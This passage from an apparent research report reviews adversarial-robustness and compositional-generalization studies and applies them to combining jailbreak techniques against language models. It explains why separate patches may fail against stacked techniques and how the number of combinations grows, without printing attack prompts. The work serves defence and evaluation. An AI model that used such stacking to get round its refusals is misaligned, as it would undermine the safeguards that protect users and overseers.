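Tramèr and Boneh then considered an "affine" attacker, who combines two attacks by using up to a fraction $\beta$ of the strength permitted for one and up to $1-\beta$ of the strength permitted for the other. At $\beta=0.5$, for example, the attacker may use half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation.

For some classifiers and attacks, this flexibility is worthless. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the total. If $w$ is the list of weights, a change $r$ to the input moves the score by $w^\top r$, the weighted sum of the changes. Mixing two kinds of noise, $r_1$ and $r_2$, moves it by

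$$w^\top\big(\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2\big)=\beta\,w^\top r_1+(1-\beta)\,w^\top r_2$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of the two separate effects. This proves their Claim 3, that a linear classifier makes exactly as many errors against the affine attacker as against the union when both attacks are noise of limited size. The half-strength row of the table above is an example.

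Croce and Hein give a geometric version in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019). A linear classifier divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary. If every input the attacker can reach with either kind of noise lies on one side of the boundary, so does every point on a line between two of those inputs.

Claim 3 depends on the split budget. An attacker who can use both kinds of noise at full strength adds their effects together, as in the margin model. Rowe and colleagues object that the split budget constrains the affine attacker too much, since faint noise is no easier to see on a rotated image than on an upright one.

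It also depends on the flat boundary. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a case in which a non-linear classifier gets at least 65% of inputs right against the union of faint and concentrated noise, but no classifier beats 50% against the affine attacker. Faint noise at full strength ruins only the weak clues, and concentrated noise ruins only the strong one, so the classifier can still use whatever is left. The affine attacker puts two thirds of the budget into faint noise and the remaining third into concentrated noise, which is just enough to erase both kinds of clue and leave the input with no information about its label.

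Mixing noise with rotations and shifts helps the attacker even when the classifier is linear. This is Theorem 4, which assumes that the classifier gives its largest weight to the strong clue and positive weights to the rest. The proof exploits the fact that a small movement can do as much damage as a large one. Count the score in units of the most that full-strength noise can remove, and let $N$ be the number of positions to which a movement can send the strong clue. Tramèr and Boneh construct an input with a score of 1.1. Full-strength noise removes 1 and leaves 0.1, so the classifier is still right. The most damaging movement also removes 1 and leaves 0.1. But that movement needs only $2/N$ of the budget, and the attacker can spend the rest on noise:

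$$1.1-1-\Big(1-\frac{2}{N}\Big)=-0.9+\frac{2}{N}$$

The result is negative whenever $N$ is greater than 2, so the mixture succeeds even though each attack fails on its own. With 49 positions, the score falls to about −0.86. The theorem shows only that such inputs exist, and experiments are needed to find out how common they are.

### Results on digits and photographs

Tramèr and Boneh ran those experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained networks on the worse of two attacks for each image and never on a mixture. They then tested each network on 1,000 images, first against the union and then against the affine attacker. The "specialist ceiling" in the table is the highest accuracy one network could reach against the union if learning to resist one attack did not reduce its accuracy against the other. It comes from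 the accuracies of networks each trained and tested on a single attack.

| Images and attacks | Specialist ceiling | Union | Affine mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, faint noise and movement | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, faint noise and movement | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, faint and concentrated noise | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Training against both attacks lowered accuracy by about 5 to 8 percentage points compared with the ceiling. Mixing noise with movement then lowered it by another 21 points for the MNIST network and almost 10 for the CIFAR-10 network, even though the attacker had to split one budget between the two. Mixing the two kinds of noise lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Tramèr and Boneh interpret this small drop as consistent with Claim 3, since networks behave almost linearly close to a given image.

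These networks were trained against each attack but never against the two together, so this directly tests the report's question for images. Their resistance carried over almost completely to a mixture of two kinds of noise, but much less well to a mixture of noise and movement.

The same images tended to be vulnerable to both attacks. The CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of noise correctly classified 65.7% of images under faint noise and 62.5% under concentrated noise. If these successes had been independent, it would have resisted both attacks on about 41% of images, but it did so on 61.1%. In terms of the margin model, some images seem to start with enough margin to withstand each attack, and others with too little to withstand either.

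Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image also leaves a trace, in the form of black pixels at the edges, and Tramèr and Boneh note that a classifier could check for them. It could send images with black edges to a specialist in movement and the rest to a specialist in noise, which would achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks. The classifiers they trained never learned to do this. It would also be a poor defence against a mixture, because an image with both movement and noise would go to the movement specialist, which got 0% right under noise. A language model that detects a technique can more safely refuse, whereas these classifiers always had to name a category.

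Tramèr and Boneh did not test mixtures of noise types on MNIST, because training had given the networks gradients that misled the standard attack search. That search follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A network trained only on faint noise kept 78% accuracy against one gradient-based attack with a third type of noise, but a search that ignored gradients cut this to 14%. Training had made the weakness harder to find without removing it, and a jailbreak patch can look successful for the same reason.

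### How many combinations there are

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by training on every combination, but the number grows quickly. With $n$ techniques, each used at most once, the number of ordered sequences of length $k$ is

$$\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}=n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)$$

The 12 techniques that Bugnot and colleagues used can be combined into 132 ordered pairs, 1,320 ordered triples and 11,880 ordered quadruples. Counting every length up to 12, there are about 1.3 billion sequences. The compute needed for Tramèr and Boneh's training method grows in proportion to the number of attacks, so treating each combination as a separate attack soon becomes impractical.

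That rules out patching every combination separately, but defence may still be possible, because a model can learn a rule that covers many cases. In the detector model, 12 detectors cover all 11,880 quadruples, since detecting any one of the four techniques is enough to flag the prompt. In the margin model, a margin above 24 is enough to resist any four techniques that each reduce it by 6. A model that could always recover the underlying request and judge it directly would need no list of combinations.

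*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that learning such a rule can take few examples of combinations. Its tasks have $T$ steps with $D$ options each, so there are $D^T$ possible tasks. Under the paper's assumptions, a learner that trains on about $D\ln(100DT)$ randomly chosen tasks can identify a new one with at most a 2% chance of error. With 12 options and four steps, that is 102 training tasks out of 20,736.

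The theorem's assumptions are generous. The learner has unlimited examples of each training task, sees the output of every step, and gets worked examples of the new task before performing it. A jailbreak prompt shows the model only the final text. The 102 training tasks are also combinations, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model that has practised only on single techniques. Abedsoltan and colleagues also show that a model may train on nearly all the tasks and still fail on the rest if the training tasks are badly chosen.

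Software testers face a similarly rapid growth in combinations when a fault appears only if certain events happen in a certain order. A single test that runs through 12 events contains 66 ordered pairs, 220 triples and 495 quadruples, so relatively few well-chosen tests can cover every possible ordering of each length. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, 2 tests are enough for every ordered pair of 12 events, 16 for every triple and 86 for every quadruple. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) proves that some test always covers at least $1/t!$ of the sequences of length $t$ still uncovered. For a given $t$, the number of tests therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of events.

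Jailbreak testers can't simply copy this method. It works because a fault that depends on two events still appears when ten other events also occur. A prompt with 12 techniques would probably be unreadable, and the techniques would interfere with one another. Testers would have to use shorter combinations, each of which covers far fewer sequences.

### From pixels to language

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreaks lack most of the features that made it possible to study attacks on image classifiers rigorously. One such feature is a natural limit on the attacker. Researchers can cap how much each pixel changes, but they have no agreed way to measure the size of a change to a prompt, and any text that obtains harmful help counts as a successful attack. It is hard to say what half of a role play would be, so neither the affine attacker nor the reassurance of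 Claim 3 has a clear counterpart in language. People who jailbreak language models use each technique at whatever strength works, so the relevant threat is the full composition $C(x)$.

Small changes to text often alter its meaning, whereas faint noise on a picture of a cat doesn't change what the picture shows. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a study by Hou and colleagues in which 56.5% of word-replacement attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. After two rewrites, a prompt may no longer be a request for what the attacker wanted, so a model that answers it hasn't necessarily failed.

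Automated methods are better than people at attacking image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger jailbreaks for language models. When an automated search fails to find a working combination of jailbreak techniques, it is therefore weaker evidence that a language model is safe than a failed search for attacks would be for an image classifier.

The relation between union and composition still holds for language models, because it depends only on what the attacker is allowed to do. The margin model could also apply to them, if different techniques weaken the same internal tendency to refuse.

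The impossibility results apply less well to jailbreaks, which favours the defender. They rely on attacks that erase the information a classifier needs or make inputs with opposite labels look identical. A jailbreak has to leave the request readable for the model to give useful help. A model that understands the request well enough to answer it usually has enough information to recognize it as harmful. The exception is a request that is harmful only because of the sender's purpose. A novelist and an attacker could send the same prompt, and no amount of training on prompts would let the model tell them apart.

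## Image classifiers trained on each attack and tested on both

Tramèr and Boneh's attacker had to divide one budget between noise and movement. Rowe and colleagues let the attacker use both at full strength. They trained copies of one network on different sets of attacks and tested every copy on every set. One copy's training data included noisy images and moved images, but none that were both. Its accuracy on images that were both noisy and moved is a direct test of whether separate patches protect image classifiers against a combination.

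### Five training sets

Rowe and colleagues used TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term penalizes mistakes on unaltered images. The second looks through the allowed alterations $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the one that changes the network's output most, and penalizes that change. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness. The networks differed in what $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contained:

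- Noise: a small change to every pixel.
- Movement: a rotation of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Training tried ten random movements and kept the worst.
- Union: noise or movement, whichever changed the output more.
- Composition: the worst of ten movements, with noise then fitted to the moved image.
- All: noise, movement or the composition, chosen at random for each image.

The tests were harsher than the training. They tried 300 movements per image and used a stronger search for noise, called Adaptive AutoAttack.

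### What separate training achieved

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 photographs that each network classified correctly, with $\beta=6$.

| Trained on | Unaltered | Noise | Movement | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| Movement | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Union | 84.72 | 50.66 | 77.39 | 49.86 | 14.25 |
| Composition | 82.77 | 39.84 | 68.01 | 38.62 | 19.40 |
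| All | 83.65 | 49.45 | 76.01 | 49.17 | 35.33 |

The network trained on both attacks was protected against each one, with accuracy within 5 percentage points of the networks trained on that attack alone. But its accuracy fell from 49.86% when the attacker could use either noise or movement to 14.25% when the attacker combined them. So on at least 35% of the images, noise and movement each failed alone but succeeded together.

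Combining the two attacks also lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Movement alone lowered this network's accuracy by 7 points, and noise alone lowered it by 34. If those losses had added up, the network would still have classified 43% of the images correctly.

Separate training did help a little. A network with no adversarial training scored zero against the composition, and the noise specialist scored 3.52%.

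Some of the drop may be inherent, since the composition includes every attack in the union and even a perfectly trained network might do worse against it. The network trained on all three kinds of attack is a fairer standard. It did about as well against the union (49.17%) but scored 35.33% against the composition, a drop of 14 points instead of 36. The two networks have the same architecture, so the 21-point gap between them comes from training. The remaining 14 points could be unavoidable, or better training might recover some of them.

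The composition-only network did worse than the "all" network even on the attack it was trained for. Rowe and colleagues conclude that alternating between attacks helps, and they found that the "all" network's outputs changed least when they moved an image and added noise. This does little to explain the advantage, which is also inconsistent. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, composition-only training did better than "all" training against the composition at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=3$, and slightly worse at $\beta=6$.

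The results on digits otherwise follow the same pattern. At $\beta=6$, the union-trained network scored 91.25% against the union and 44.52% against the composition, while the "all" network scored 90.33% and 61.74%.

The MNIST results also show that testing attacks one at a time can miss large differences in robustness to their composition. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased the union-trained network's accuracy against the union only slightly, from 89.67% to 91.25%, but doubled its accuracy against the composition, from 21.97% to 44.52%.

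These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences may be due to chance. The figures may also be too high, because the test found the most damaging movement first and added noise only to the resulting image. A different movement might have left the network more vulnerable to noise.

### Was the union training too weak?

The training method, rather than the missing combinations, could be to blame. Rowe and colleagues trained on the union with what Tramèr and Boneh call the "max" strategy, which searches for each attack separately and trains on whichever result is worse. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that both this strategy and the "average" strategy, which trains on the results of every search, were unreliable.

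Their alternative, multi steepest descent, runs a single search. At each step it tries a small change of each kind and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The search can therefore switch from one kind of noise to another, which separate searches can't do. The table shows accuracy against the union of faint noise, concentrated noise and an intermediate kind.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
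|---|---|---|
| Max | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Average | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 47.0% |

The ranking of the two simpler methods reverses between the datasets. Both were also hard to tune. On MNIST, the max strategy exceeded 40% under only a tenth of the training settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while their own method exceeded 50% under about four tenths of them.

However, weak union training probably doesn't explain Rowe and colleagues' result. Their union-trained network had the highest accuracy against the union on CIFAR-10, so the max strategy had worked. Multi steepest descent would not have supplied the missing combinations either. After every step, it brings the altered image back within the limit for one kind of noise, so no training image receives the full amount of two kinds.

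### A limit on linear classifiers

Rowe and colleagues also proved that the composition defeats every linear classifier in the artificial task from Tramèr and Boneh's proofs. One of the $d$ numbers in each input is the strong clue, and the rest are weak clues, which lean towards the label by an average of $\eta$, which is at least $1/\sqrt d$. The attacker can move the strong clue to any of $d/8$ positions and then change every number by $2\eta$, enough to make the weak clues lean the other way. No linear classifier can then be right more than half the time, although one can exceed 99% when nobody attacks.

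The proof works out what weights the best linear classifier would need:

1. It must ignore positions that the strong clue can't reach, because noise has turned the weak clues there into evidence for the wrong label.
2. It must give some weight to every position the strong clue can reach. Otherwise the attacker would move the clue to a position that the classifier ignores.
3. Those weights must be equal, or the attacker would move the clue to the position with the least weight.

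The best classifier therefore adds up $d/8$ numbers with equal weight. Suppose the label is +1 and the strong clue is correct. After the attack, that clue contributes $1-2\eta$ and each of the others contributes $-\eta$ on average, for an average total of

$$1-2\eta-\eta\Big(\frac d8-1\Big)=1-\eta\Big(\frac d8+1\Big)$$

An MNIST image has 784 numbers. With $\eta=1/28$, the total is $1-99/28$, or about −2.5, so the classifier is wrong more often than right. The paper states the theorem for $d\ge24$, but the last step of the proof has a sign error, and the corrected argument needs $d\ge47$, which images far exceed.

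Deep networks can do better than this limit, and the "all" network's 35% accuracy on ten categories is well above guessing. The theorem still helps explain why resisting the composition is hard. Movement forces the classifier to rely on many positions, and noise then corrupts most of them.

### Training on the whole and testing on the parts

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) ran nearly the reverse experiment. They combined six alterations: changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast; a rotation of up to 10 degrees; and faint noise. Their attack applies the alterations in sequence and searches for the most damaging strength of each.

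The attack also learns the order in which to apply the alterations. Six alterations have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every image, so the algorithm keeps a six-by-six table of weights, with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each alteration. It blends the alterations according to the weights, adjusts the weights to raise the loss, and uses the resulting weights to choose an order.

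The order of the alterations made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against noise classified 10.8% of images correctly when the six alterations came in random order and 3.7% when the attack optimized the order. Hsiung and colleagues tested pairs of alterations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Rotation followed by noise fooled a noise-trained network on 60.6% of the images it had originally classified correctly, while noise followed by rotation fooled it on 52.5%. The other four alterations also worked better before noise than after it. This is probably because noise added last is fitted to the exact image the network receives, while a later alteration disturbs that fit.

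The defence, generalized adversarial training, starts with a noise-trained network and continues training it on images with all six alterations. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, the attack also learns the order in which to apply the alterations.

| Training | Unaltered | Noise alone | Five edits, no noise | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
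| Noise | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| All six, random order | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| All six, learned order | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training against noise alone halved the network's accuracy against the five edits, compared with ordinary training. So a patch for one attack can weaken a model against combinations of others. Training on all six together greatly improved accuracy against both combinations, but lowered accuracy against noise alone by 7 to 10 points.

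Every combination that Hsiung and colleagues tested was a subset or a reordering of the one used in training, so none included a new alteration, though they describe the resulting networks as robust to "any combination of such attacks". The pairs and triples had not appeared by themselves in training, but the training attack could already produce them because each alteration could have a strength of zero. Few of the orders can have been new either, because a full CIFAR-10 run with random ordering has about 3,700 batches, enough to use each of the 720 orders about five times.

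Hsiung and colleagues did not train a network on the six alterations separately, so their results don't show how well such training protects against the alterations combined.

One of their control experiments suggests that developers must choose training combinations carefully. They edited images with random strengths and in random orders, then did standard noise training on the results. In a larger network, this raised accuracy against the five edits from 8.1% to 47.5%, and against all six alterations from 1.5% to 9.8%. Searching for damaging combinations during training raised the same scores to 67.8% and 20.1%. Random combinations thus achieved about two thirds of the search method's improvement against the five edits, but less than half of its improvement against all six alterations. Researchers have since tried training language models on combinations too.

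The group's public benchmark, *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), ranks classifiers by their accuracy against all six alterations. For ten leading noise-trained models, that ranking correlated only 0.38 with the ranking by accuracy against noise alone, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With ten models, two unrelated rankings could easily correlate that much by chance. One model on the leaderboard scored 66.1% against noise and 4.9% against all six alterations. A model with generalized adversarial training scored 41.9% against noise and 21.7% against all six.

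### Adding patches one at a time

Rowe and colleagues exposed their union-trained network to both attacks throughout training, but developers usually learn of attacks one by one. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on CIFAR-10 by training a network against one kind of noise, then fine-tuning it as three more attacks arrived: small spatial distortions, a second kind of noise, and recolouring.

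Fine-tuning only on the newest attack undid earlier patches. Accuracy against spatial distortions was 54.5% just after the patch for them, 11.2% after the next patch and 3.9% after the last. By then, accuracy against the union of all four attacks was 2.5%. Fine-tuning on the worst of all the known attacks kept accuracy against the union at 36.0%. A developer who drops old attacks from training may therefore lose protection against individual attacks before anyone combines them.

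Dai and colleagues also made one patch protect against other attacks by adding a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores for the possible labels. When the network was trained against only the first kind of noise, the penalty raised accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2% against the spatial distortions, and from 1.2% to 31.3% against the union of all four attacks. In the margin model, the penalty makes each attack, including those the developer has not seen, remove less of the margin.

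Dai and colleagues tested their attacks singly, so it is unknown how well the penalty works against compositions. A simple inequality shows what it would have to achieve. Let $h(x)$ be the network's scores for image $x$. If the attacker applies A and then B, the total change in the scores satisfies

$$\|h(B(A(x)))-h(x)\|\le\|h(A(x))-h(x)\|+\|h(B(A(x)))-h(A(x))\|$$

Training against A limits the first term on the right. Training against B limits how far B moves the scores of an ordinary image. But the last term is B's effect on an image that A has already altered, and separate training doesn't limit that directly. This fits the results of Rowe and colleagues, whose union-trained network resisted noise much better on upright images than on rotated ones.

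Training on a wider range of attacks doesn't necessarily fill this gap. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained on 21 attacks, including noise, fog and image compression. Their method uses one attack per training step, favouring attacks that have recently improved overall robustness. On CIFAR-10 it raised average accuracy under attack from 33.5% to 51.8%, in about a twentieth of the time needed by methods that compute every attack at each step. They note that real images can be altered in several ways at once, but their averages come from attacks applied one at a time.

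Even a union of noise types remains difficult to defend against. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten published models lost an average of 23.5 points when the test changed from one kind of noise to the worst of several. Papers on better defences, such as *S2O* (2026) and *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), still measure success against a union of noise types. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, *Robust CurveMoE* reaches 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for multi steepest descent.

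Some researchers train models on the combinations they expect. For face recognition, *StyleAT* (2026) adds noise to faces that an attack has already edited, to defend against both at once. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes learned models that each imitate one natural change, such as bad weather or a change in camera contrast. Chaining two of these models produces images with both changes, and classifiers trained on these images were nearly 25% more robust than the baselines. The method doesn't need real photographs that show both changes, which can be hard to collect, but the developer still has to choose which changes to combine.

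## When neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts

Rowe and colleagues' network, trained separately on noise and movement, resisted each one but mostly failed when an attacker combined them. Even without an attacker, a network can learn every part of a task and still fail when the parts appear in a new combination. Researchers call the ability to handle such combinations compositional generalization, and they have measured which kinds of training produce it.

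### A command learned on its own

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks on SCAN, a small artificial language in which each command has one correct translation into actions. For example, "jump left twice" means turn left, jump, turn left, jump. The language has 13 words, which form 20,910 commands. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading translation models. They trained the networks on some of the commands and tested them on others. Accuracy depended on how they divided the commands between training and testing.

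| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands for other actions | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands for other actions | "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

The random split shows that networks don't need to see most combinations. Networks trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, were about 93% accurate on the rest.

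The "jump" split shows that the networks need to see an action within longer sequences during training. "Jump" made up a tenth of their training, and they had learned "run twice" and "walk twice", but they still could not carry out "jump twice". They had seen the jumping action only in answer to the single word "jump". "Turn left" was easier because the same action occurs in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen how it fits into a longer sequence.

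Adding a few combinations to the training greatly improved accuracy on the remaining ones. Accuracy rose to 38.3% with 8 different commands that used "jump" in a longer phrase, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32.

Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. One network had learned most uses of "turn left" and correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice", but it mistranslated "jump right and turn left". Testers therefore can't assume that a network that handles a complicated combination will also handle a simpler one.

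*Compositionality decomposed*, a 2019 paper on how networks generalize, describes a follow-up by Loula and colleagues in which networks also failed on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". This is arguably a fairer test than one using a word the networks had seen only in isolation.

### Training a network to combine

Six years later, Lake and Baroni largely solved the "jump" problem without changing the basic design of the network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network sees a few commands with their translations, including one word that appears only by itself, and then has to translate a longer phrase containing that word. The word meanings change from one task to the next, so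 memorizing translations is useless and the network has to learn how to combine whatever words it is given.

The table compares the error rates of this method with those of ordinary training on the same kind of network.

| SCAN test | Ordinary training | Training on many small tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" inside longer commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| New phrases with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
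| New phrases with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |

The "around right" and "opposite right" tests combine words that the network was already trained on, much as a jailbreak might combine two techniques that a model has encountered before. The ordinary transformer still failed at least half the time.

The improved network had learned to put new words into familiar kinds of phrase, but it was wrong on every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than it had practised. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method does not automatically handle "unpractised forms of generalization".

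### How many skills a language model can combine

Language models are trained on far more varied text than a SCAN network, so they might combine skills without special practice. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* with 101 language skills from areas such as rhetoric, logic and common sense. In each test, the model is given a topic and some skills, and must write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills.

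They fine-tuned small models on texts written by GPT-4. The training texts combined 53 of the skills in twos and threes, while the other 48 appeared only one at a time. The table shows how often Llama-2-13B earned full marks when tested on combinations of those 48.

| Skills per training text | 1 skill in the test | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
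| One | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One to three | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's success with one skill but hardly changed its success with three. The model succeeded 87% of the time with one skill, so if combining skills added no difficulty, it would succeed about 66% of the time with three ($0.87^3$). It succeeded only 5% of the time, partly because the test also required the three skills to fit into two sentences.

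Training a model to combine some skills also helped it combine skills it had never practised combining, and training on up to three skills at once helped it combine four. A small number of three-skill examples was enough to improve its results. When Zhao and colleagues tested on all 101 skills, a model trained on 8,000 texts, including about 2,000 with three skills, succeeded at combining four skills 11% of the time. The success rate was 1% after training on about 10,000 texts with only one or two skills.

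Training on single skills did help Mistral-7B, which was better at combining skills to begin with. Its score with three skills rose from 8% to 20%, though training on combinations raised it to 49%.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found an even sharper difference. They taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 functions that alter a string of characters, one function at a time, under meaningless names so that the model could not guess what each did. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on either single functions or pairs, rewarding correct final answers. They tested it by nesting functions that had not appeared in this second stage of training.

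After training on single functions, the model was right about 90% of the time on one function, less than 25% on two and almost never on three or more. If combining functions added no difficulty, 90% accuracy per function would have given about 81% on two and 73% on three. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three functions, and from 1% to 15% on four.

Several other experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning on separate skills is a poor way to teach combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after such training, models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematical problems, joined so that solving one required the answer to the other, and found better results on chains of three.

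### Why practice on single steps is not enough

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one copy of each model on single operations and another on sequences of operations. The operations were adding items to a data structure, such as a list, and deleting them. When additions and deletions were mixed, the copy trained on single operations did little or no better on sequences than the untrained model. The copy trained on sequences improved on them and did about as well as the other copy on single operations. The pattern held for three models from different developers.

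They also derived a limit on how often a model can fail a composed task. Let $c$ be a situation the model may face, meaning a skill together with the input it must work on. Let $q(c)$ be the share of single-skill training that consists of $c$, and $\mu_t(c)$ the chance of facing $c$ at step $t$ of a composed task if there have been no mistakes so far. If $\epsilon$ is the model's error rate on single steps as they occur in training, then over $T$ steps

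$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le C\,\epsilon,\qquad C=\max_c\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

Suppose a model gets 0.1% of single steps wrong. If each situation is as common in composed tasks as it was in training, $C$ for a five-step task is 5, and the model fails at most 0.5% of the time. But suppose all its mistakes occur in one situation that makes up 0.1% of training but appears in half of all composed tasks. Then $C$ is 500, and the model can fail half the time with the same error rate on single steps.

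Combined jailbreaks could produce such situations, because patching each technique separately gives a model little or no training on text altered by one technique and then another.

However, this limit does not apply directly to refusals, because recognizing one technique can be enough for a model to refuse, whereas answering a composed task correctly requires getting every step right.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates the ability

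Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Yuan and colleagues argue that it teaches a new ability to combine functions. When they fine-tuned the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same pairs of functions, instead of using reinforcement learning, accuracy on combinations of three functions rose by less than one percentage point. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that imitation helped early and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

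In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached the more modest conclusion that reinforcement learning chose between methods and made them more reliable, but produced no new ones. They fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic problems with two to five steps, then applied reinforcement learning to problems with six to nine. A model that had seen two solution methods learned which one suited each problem and scored at least 95% on the longer problems, while models that had seen only one stayed at about 50% to 60%.

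The two findings are largely compatible. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had already been trained on chains of steps before reinforcement learning began, while Yuan and colleagues' model was first trained on combinations during it. Both models then handled longer chains than they had been trained on. Reinforcement learning is not always necessary, since Zhao and colleagues achieved their gains by imitation alone. In all the successful experiments, the training included combinations.

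### Coverage, variety, depth and scale

Training can't include every combination, so the developer's choice of combinations matters. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied this with artificial tasks, each made by combining a few modules from a larger set. They trained ordinary networks on some combinations and tested them on the rest.

Every module had to appear in training, and rarely seen modules lowered performance. Over-representing a few modules didn't lower performance, as long as the others were common enough. A newly discovered jailbreak technique is likely to be one of the rare parts at first, because the developer has few examples of it.

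The training combinations also had to be connected through shared parts. Suppose training includes A with B and C with D. These two pairs have no part in common. Adding B with C connects them, even though A with D is still missing. Redhardt and colleagues prove that without such links, different rules can fit the training data equally well but give different results for the missing combinations.

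Patching techniques one at a time leaves them unconnected, because the model never sees two of them together in training. A model trained to refuse harmful requests disguised with technique A, and separately with technique B, could have learned to refuse harmful requests in any disguise or only in those two. Both rules fit the training data perfectly but can lead to different responses when an attacker combines A and B. Applying the result to jailbreaks is an inference, since Redhardt and colleagues did not study refusals.

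*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models' accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on combinations of visual features missing from their training data. Adding more images of combinations already in the training data was not enough to fix this, but increasing the number of values a feature could take did help, even with the same number of images.

Longer combinations are a separate obstacle. Training on combinations of two or three parts often helped models handle one or two more parts, but the benefit shrank quickly. Llama-2-13B, trained on combinations of up to three skills, scored 37% on combinations of three but only 2% on combinations of five. A model that resists pairs of jailbreak techniques may therefore still fail against longer combinations.

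The effect of scale depends on the other conditions. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks consistently generalized better when trained on enough combinations, and that the number needed grew more slowly than the number possible. But they cite several studies in which the performance gap between familiar and new combinations did not close as models grew. In tests of language skills, GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, while the much smaller Llama-2-70B struggled with three. The right training examples can partly make up for a model's smaller size. After fine-tuning, the even smaller Llama-2-13B combined three skills successfully 33% of the time, when no earlier model except GPT-4 had passed 15%.

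### Understanding and refusal

Because a combined jailbreak works only if the model can still read the request, compositional generalization serves the attacker as well as the developer. Let $D$ be the set of combinations that a model can decode well enough to answer, and $R$ the set under which it still refuses harmful requests. The combinations that work for an attacker are those in $D$ but not in $R$:

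$$V=D\setminus R$$

A model is safe from combined attacks only if it refuses harmful requests under every combination of techniques it can follow. A model that can follow combinations of at most two techniques and refuses under all of them is safe, even if it would not recognize a harmful request under five. A successor that can follow five techniques but refuses reliably under only three is not safe, although its refusals have improved. The second case is an example of mismatched generalization applied to combinations.

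Understanding a combined request can be harder than refusing it. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that success depends on recognizing that a task is a composition and matching each skill to the right step. To answer a request under several encodings, a model must recognize that they are combined and apply the right decoding skill at each step, but it may be able to refuse without doing this.

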